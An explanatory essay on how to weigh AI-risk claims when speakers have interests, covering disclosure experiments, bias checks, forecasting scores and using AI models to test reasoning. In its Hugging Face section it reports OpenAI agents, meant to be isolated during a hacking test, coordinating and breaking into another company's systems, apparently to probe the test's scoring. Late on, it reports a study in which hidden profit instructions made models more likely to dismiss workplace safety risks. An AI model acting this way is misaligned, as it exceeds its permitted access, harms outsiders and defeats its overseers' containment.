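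A speaker's motive matters much less when outsiders can check the claim. Suppose an independent laboratory checks a company's model for a danger, using a test that detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises your estimate that the danger is real from 10% to 47%, whatever result the company hoped for. But if the company chose the test or decided whether to publish the result, you still have to allow for selection.

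### Does it help when speakers admit their interests?

Telling listeners about a speaker's interests can make them worse at judging what he says, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to estimate how much money was in six jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate answers. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote down a suggested value for the estimators.

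In the experiment, estimators received advice and guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, estimators read in large type under the advice that the adviser would gain from a high guess. Cain gives the detailed results in his dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

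| Average | Adviser wants accuracy | Adviser secretly wants a high guess | Adviser openly wants a high guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Revealing the conflict of interest raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the estimate grew by only about $2.50, so estimators didn't allow for all the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and seem to have earned less, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

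The average estimate in the last column is almost exactly right, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Students also tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, so lowering an inflated suggestion sometimes made their estimates less accurate.

To avoid that problem, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment with 261 people, using the prices of local houses. Advisers who wanted accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those who secretly wanted a high guess suggested about $236,000, and those who had to reveal this suggested about $255,000. Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

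The researchers suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. Advisers may also have felt less guilty, since the estimators had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later reported experiments on both explanations.

Listeners also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Someone who hears an interested speaker give a p(doom) of 50% and tries to ignore it may still choose a higher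 figure than she otherwise would have.

Disclosure has worked better in some later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews studies in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but their point applies well to AI risk, where a biased speaker can sincerely believe what he says and nobody can show him the right answer soon afterwards, as an experimenter can. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) reports another coin-jar experiment and suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

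Speakers should still disclose their interests, because readers can't estimate a likelihood ratio properly without knowing what a speaker gains. But readers shouldn't assume that an honest disclosure has made the advice any less biased.

### Motives that fit any speaker

It is easy to invent a selfish motive for anything a person says. If an AI company warns of danger, a critic can say it wants to impress investors, and if it offers reassurance, he can say it wants to avoid regulation. Campaigners can be accused of seeking donations when they sound alarmed and access to ministers when they sound calm. Such an explanation gives us little reason to distrust a statement if the critic could have explained the opposite statement just as easily.

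Using a likelihood ratio helps a little, because the critic has to estimate how often the company would warn if the danger were real and how often if it weren't. It works best if he chooses both numbers before he hears what the company says. But people can still choose numbers that suit them. Someone who trusts the company might put the chance of a false warning at 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the warning would raise his estimate from 10% to 25%. A cynic might put it at 0.85 and stay close to 10%. Past behaviour would help settle the matter if we had many cases in which a company warned, or didn't, and we later learned the truth, but we have none for existential risk.

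Motives can affect what people believe, even though it's easy to invent motives for someone. Being randomly assigned a side changed the competition debaters' beliefs. With an executive or a campaigner, we usually have to guess both what he wants and how much it has influenced him, so his interests alone shouldn't change our beliefs much in either direction.

### How likely must a catastrophe be before we study it?

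The philosopher Huw Price thinks that when a risk is grave enough, arguments about motive are mostly irrelevant. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI fearmongering and said it benefited technology companies. Price co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has an interest too, but readers can check his argument for themselves.

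His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If NASA's managers had suspected its engineers of exaggerating tenfold to protect themselves from blame, and had discounted the estimate to match, they would still have arrived at a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the target.

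Price suggests, very roughly, that a risk to the whole species should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million. Even the lowest estimate in the first table above, 3%, is about 300,000 times higher. If your own estimate is anywhere near 3%, how much you discount a speaker who has a stake in the issue won't change whether the risk deserves study.

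One objection is Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause a disaster if you refuse. If only the size of the disaster matters, he can always invent one big enough to make you pay, however unlikely it is. Similarly, anyone who wants funding could exaggerate how bad a catastrophe would be instead of how likely it is. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The reply is fair because many of the AI researchers who give such a disaster at least a 10% chance neither work for the leading companies nor campaign about AI. But it still requires us to judge whom to trust.

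Price's argument is also much stronger for studying a risk than for any particular remedy. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Doctors can do that because a blood test is cheap and a missed heart attack can kill, but they don't operate on everyone with chest pain. Research on AI risk is also cheap, while a long worldwide halt to AI development could delay new medicines, so deciding on a halt requires better estimates of the danger and of what a halt would sacrifice.

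## Which checks on your own judgement work?

People who search their own minds for signs of bias about AI usually conclude that they are unbiased. For *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated how much they and the average American showed each bias on a nine-point scale, giving themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. The students may have thought Stanford students were cleverer than other people, so the researchers asked the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but remained (5.05 against 5.85).

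The second class didn't claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination or the fear of public speaking. People notice those failings in themselves, but as Pronin (2007) points out in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, bias tends to operate without the person's awareness. An engineer who looks for flaws only in the studies that worry her will remember finding real flaws, and the memory won't feel like bias to her.

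This difference between how people see their own biases and other people's is called the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but they doubt that all of it is a failure of self-knowledge. Researchers usually begin by telling participants that people in general show a bias, so someone who then rates the average person as biased may only be agreeing with what she has just read. Still, just after reading that most people overrate themselves, 58% of participants in the first experiment thought the most objective measures available would confirm their self-ratings.

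Intelligence doesn't offer much protection against bias, so clever readers have as much reason as anyone to check their own judgement. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on measures of ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots about their own biases, although Mandel and colleagues note that a later study didn't find this pattern. A *New Yorker* article took the 2012 result to mean that clever people are more biased in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong post, corrected this, noting that West and his colleagues had twice written that most biases are weaker in people with more ability. But myside bias, the tendency to treat evidence in ways that favour your own side, has very little relation to intelligence, according to a review by Stanovich et al. (2013).

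### What happened at Hugging Face?

Trying the checks on a real dispute shows what they can do. Some people treated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI is dangerous, while others saw it as a story that helped AI companies look powerful. Before applying any check, we need to separate what happened from what people think it means.

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

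Each of the three main accounts came from people who could see different things and had different interests.

| Account | What its authors could see | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | The effects on its own systems | Customers may lose trust in a site that admits a break-in, though a formidable attacker is a better excuse than weak security |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its agents' records and its own safeguards | The attack exposed it to lawsuits and regulation, but also showed how capable its agents were |
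| METR, 26 August | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages | It needs AI companies' cooperation for its work, but attracts donors who worry about AI |

METR's general policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access to them. The lack of payment removes one reason to please OpenAI, but METR's account still isn't fully independent, because METR had to rely on OpenAI for evidence of what the agents had done. If OpenAI had withheld some records, both reports could be wrong in the same way. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give Hugging Face a reason to share its new owner's dislike of alarm, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack seven weeks before that.

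The order of events is the best evidence that OpenAI didn't make the story up. Hugging Face, the victim, reported a break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. For the attack to be a hoax, Hugging Face would have had to help OpenAI while damaging its own reputation, or OpenAI would have had to commit a crime against another company and then invite outsiders to investigate. The attack may also have made OpenAI look impressive, which is another thing "publicity story" could mean, but that is no reason to doubt that it happened.

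The attack is harder to interpret. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The attack is strong evidence that today's agents can harm outsiders when safeguards fail, because these agents did. It is much weaker evidence about human extinction. We would expect such incidents if advanced AI were going to escape our control for good, but also if companies ran hacking tests with poor safeguards and then improved the safeguards.

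### Considering the opposite

Of the checks that take only a few minutes, considering the opposite has the best evidence. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it on people with strong views about the death penalty, who tend to find more fault with studies that contradict them. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Asking this question corrected more of the bias than the instruction to be fair did. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had the same result.

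Someone who tries to be fair probably thinks she already is. The question about the opposite result gives her a specific task and directs her attention to flaws she would not otherwise have looked for.

We can ask this question about METR's investigation. Someone who dismisses it because METR relied on OpenAI's records should ask whether he would have called the same records unreliable if they had shown an employee secretly directing the agents. Someone who found the report convincing should ask whether she would have complained that the investigation was brief and depended on OpenAI if METR had spent the same time on the same records and concluded that nothing worrying had happened. If so, she should make the same complaint now.

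Later results have been mixed. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read about a real Dutch murder case in which the police had secured the conviction of an innocent man who had confessed. They then saw new evidence that he could hardly have reached the park in time for the murder. Half listed ways this evidence supported their earlier answer, and the other half listed ways it contradicted that answer.

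Both groups gave the innocent man similar guilt ratings, but officers who had looked for contradictions were more likely to suggest next steps that could prove them wrong. The experiment may not have been a good test of whether looking for contradictions changes guilt ratings, because there was little bias to remove. In a pilot study, people who had read only the incriminating evidence rated the man's guilt at 51 out of 100 and the chance that an unknown person had done it at 41. Still, the result suggests that this sort of check may affect what people look up next before it affects what they believe.

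Lenz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people became less biased when asked to argue against their own theory, but not when they only thought up alternatives to it. So noticing that the Hugging Face attack "could have another explanation" may not be enough. You may also need to look for evidence against the explanation you prefer.

*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the method on people who had seen a high score for a supplier's past performance. Those who considered the opposite said they were 68% likely to use the supplier again, compared with 74% for the others. But the two groups rated its service almost the same, and the difference in likelihood was statistically significant only if we assume beforehand that the effect could go in just one direction.

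Using this method on a probability is also risky. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two explanations of why the method works. People may settle halfway between their first answer and its opposite, or they may feel less certain and choose something near the middle of the scale. Both would help someone who had started too near one end. But if your evidence supports a 2% chance of extinction, moving towards the middle will make your estimate worse. It is safer to use the method to judge how good a piece of evidence is, and then adjust your estimate based on that evidence.

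### Listing the weaknesses of your own case

The lawsuit experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran in the 1990s also found a way to reduce bias. In one version, after people had learned which side they were on and read the file, the researchers explained that people in their position tend to be biased, then asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the results.

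| | Didn't list weaknesses | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,674 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

These effects are very large and come from a small experiment, so they will probably shrink if other researchers repeat it. But they are more impressive given that reading about the bias, without listing any weaknesses, didn't bring people's predictions closer together. Readers did expect their opponents to be more biased, as we would expect from people with a bias blind spot.

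The weaknesses have to be ones that would bother you if your opponent mentioned them. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face attack shows that AI is dangerous might write that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, which makes the attack less surprising, and that people had failed to contain them properly. Someone who thinks it was a publicity story might write that the victim spoke first, and that a company is unlikely to seek publicity that exposes it to lawsuits. Both lists are accurate. Someone who can list only the weaknesses in the opposing view may be judging her own view less critically.

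This method has less evidence behind it than considering the opposite, but it may suit campaigners, lobbyists and company spokespeople better, because they have a side to represent. The researchers let participants keep representing the plaintiff or the defendant.

### Debiasing training

Some researchers have tried to teach people to avoid bias in general, so that they don't need to remember to ask a particular question each time. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people either watched a half-hour training video or played a computer game that showed them their mistakes and let them practise avoiding them. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or three months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

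These are good results for a single session. But the questions used to measure bias resembled those in the training, and people who know that a test is about bias will be on their guard. The training may help less when nothing reminds people of bias, such as when an AI executive reads a safety report.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to get round this in a 2019 study of 290 graduate students. All the students played a debiasing game and solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and their timetables determined which they did first. They didn't know that the case was connected to the training. Those who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer that confirmed the case's initial theory. This is the best evidence that such training carries over to another task, though assignment by timetable isn't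 as good as random assignment, and the students had nothing to gain from the wrong answer.

There is little other evidence. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports a search for studies that adequately tested whether the benefits of training lasted at least two weeks or carried over to different tasks. The search found 12 studies of the first question and only one of the second.

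Shorter training is easier to deliver, but the evidence that it works is weaker. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes an exercise in which people answer three trick questions, learn the correct answers and write down what the questions taught them. They then do better on a test of reflective thinking. That test also consists of trick questions, so doing better on it is only weak evidence that they would judge a frightening news story better.

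### Recorded and scored forecasts

People who never write their predictions down can easily misremember them as correct. Scoring written forecasts prevents this. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose you give one event an 80% chance and another a 30% chance, and only the first happens. Your scores are:

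(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09

Your average is 0.065. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If you believe that an event has probability p but state q, your expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on q. The first part is zero only if you state what you believe, so exaggerating or playing down a risk makes your expected score worse.

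But a modest distortion is hard to detect this way. Suppose someone keeps stating 14% when her evidence supports 20%, like the person in the toy model who prefers reassurance. This adds only 0.0036 to her average score. The events would happen about 20% of the time, but she would need roughly 180 forecasts before the six-point gap was twice the typical random error. A dozen predictions about AI can be enough to identify someone who is wildly overconfident, but not someone whose interests have shifted her estimates by a few percentage points.

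Some evidence suggests that people can learn to forecast better. In a four-year tournament, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training in reasoning about probability. Each year, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. This shows that the training helped, but because the organisers scored everyone, the comparison can't show how much the scoring helped.

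### How forecasters have done on AI

Good forecasters can still make the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict how AI would do on several tests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it later did.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
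| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A 2.3% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did better than the superforecasters but also greatly underestimated the pace of progress.

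A single mistaken belief about how quickly AI would improve could have caused all four failures, so they aren't independent. But the institute found signs of the same mistake in 2026, when it said recent test results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. AI 2027, written by people who were more worried about AI than most of the superforecasters, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. So each group's errors were in the direction we might have guessed from its views.

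Someone who expected AI to win a mathematics medal later than it did isn't necessarily wrong about extinction. The institute compared people's short-term accuracy with their level of concern about existential risk and found no clear relationship. We should therefore give the panels' predictions of slow progress in AI's abilities less weight than their general reputation for accuracy might suggest, but we shouldn't assume that their estimates of extinction risk are too low by the same amount.

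We can write a forecast about the Hugging Face dispute too. "AI will become more dangerous" won't do, because nobody could score it. This is better:

*During 2027, OpenAI's agents will break into another organisation's computer systems without any person having told them to. By 31 March 2028, either the victim or an investigator whom OpenAI didn't pay will have publicly confirmed it.*

Someone who thinks agents readily exceed their limits might give this a 60% chance, and someone who thinks the July attack was a single failure of containment might give it 15%. (Both figures are invented.) Their Brier scores will be 0.16 and 0.72 if it happens, and 0.36 and 0.02 if it doesn't. The condition about confirmation stops a company from settling the question by praising or excusing itself.

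If no other break-in happens, people could still argue about why, because OpenAI might have restricted its agents so tightly that they never got the chance, even if they would have taken it. And we couldn't learn from any result what OpenAI's publicists were thinking in August 2026, because a prediction can test only the parts of an interpretation that have observable consequences.

### Reasonable checks with little evidence

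In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to catch people who prefer things as they are just because they are used to them. Someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad considers whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. If they reject both, they need a reason to think the present position happens to be about right.

Suppose you don't think the attack on Hugging Face justifies stricter rules for testing AI agents. Would you prefer looser rules? If not, why think the rules in force in July 2026 were close to ideal? You may have a good answer, such as the effort and expense of changing the rules in either direction. The test only shows where you need an answer, and nobody seems to have measured whether people who use it make better judgements about AI.

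Another common suggestion is to state your opponent's case so well that they would accept it as their own. The economist Bryan Caplan turned this into a game, the ideological Turing test, in which people try to pass as believers in a view they reject. Someone who can explain the worried or the cynical view of AI risk only by calling its supporters gullible will fail. But in one of the lawsuit experiments, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to write the most convincing essay they could for the other side, and this didn't help them settle. The writers may have produced weak arguments and then found them unconvincing, so the exercise might have worked better if an opponent had marked the essays.

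You can also say in advance what would change your mind. Someone who dismissed the Hugging Face story as publicity in July could have written that he would think again if an outside investigator confirmed it. When METR confirmed it in August, he would have found it awkward to say that METR didn't count. However, this works only if such evidence is likely to appear. In the two-month debate between worried people and sceptics, answers to even the best questions anyone could find would have reduced the disagreement very little.

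### Can an AI model check your reasoning?

A chatbot can draw on a great deal of information, doesn't run out of patience and doesn't need you to like it. There is good evidence that it can change people's minds with facts. In two experiments with 2,193 people, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and then had an AI model argue against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The experiments also varied the conversations to find out what made them work.

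| What people experienced | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
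| One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning made a clear difference, although the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. The conversations also worked on people who distrusted AI, though slightly less well.

A single message achieved most of the effect, so you may not need a long discussion. You could tell the model what you believe about the Hugging Face attack and why, then ask for the strongest evidence against your view, with sources. Opening those sources matters because the facts produced most of the effect in these experiments, so an invented one could badly mislead you.

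But the researchers had chosen which side the AI would argue. Many popular conspiracy theories are clearly false, so an AI that always argues against them will usually lead people towards the truth. Nobody knows the right answer about existential risk. An AI that argued equally well against a worried person and an unworried one might change both their minds, and we wouldn't know which of them it had brought closer to the truth.

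A company can also give an AI model instructions that its users never see. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how such instructions affect judgements about safety. Eight models reviewed documents for an invented manufacturer of cleaning products. In one document, accidents at work had doubled each quarter, from one to two to four, but the safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the level that required reporting to the board. Each model reviewed the documents with and without an extra paragraph, which said that the model's main objective was to maximise profit but also warned against missing serious risks.

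Across the 3,600 trials in the study, this paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. With it, they recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, compared with 74.4% without it. Nearly all still mentioned the risk in their reasoning, but they more often used financial arguments to dismiss it. In a further experiment, telling models to pursue safety instead made almost no difference.

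So calls this motivated reasoning, like that of people. A simpler explanation is that some models treated the instruction as a hint about which answer their employer wanted. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would have the same problem. Because the documents were ambiguous, some of the extra dismissals may not have been mistakes. When the danger was unambiguous, the models raised the alarm whatever their instructions. Three of the eight models hardly changed, while two changed by more than 15 points.

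Even without instructions, a model may bring its own assumptions. Yang, who gave AI agents identical data under different labels, repeated the test with elections and military forecasts. The agents were more likely to find manipulation when the data was labelled as Venezuela's than when it was labelled as the United States'. One of the four agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same yes-or-no answers whatever the label in two of the three subjects. Clearer instructions about how to analyse the data reduced the differences in another agent's conclusions but didn't remove them.

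You can try a rough version of Yang's test on an AI model. First, you describe the July attack without names, as an incident in which one company's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and ask what it shows. Then you ask again in new conversations, once with OpenAI's name and once with a rival's. If the answer changes, it's worth asking the model why. The change may reflect relevant facts about the company, but it may also reflect the company's reputation.

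It makes sense not to rely only on an OpenAI model for a question about OpenAI. A rival's model isn't neutral either, because its maker might benefit if OpenAI is embarrassed. Two models that agree may also have learned from the same articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated separately. An AI model is therefore more useful for finding evidence and objections you can check than for telling you what to conclude.

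### A routine for one claim

Each of the following steps comes from one of the methods above, but nobody has tested them as a set. They are meant for claims important enough to spend half an hour checking.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, including the kind of harm and the date by which it would happen. Write down how likely you think it is.
2. List what happened separately from what people say it means. Look for an account by someone who would have preferred a different story, and find out who paid for it.
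3. Take the piece of evidence that influenced you most. Ask whether you would have trusted it if it had pointed the other way.
4. Write down two or three weaknesses in your own case that would worry you in an argument.
5. Ask an AI model for the best evidence against your view, and check its sources.
6. Change your probability only if you have found a fact or a flaw that justifies it. Don't move towards 50% just to seem balanced.
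7. Write a prediction that somebody who disagrees with you would accept as a fair test. Put the date in your calendar, and work out your Brier score when it arrives.
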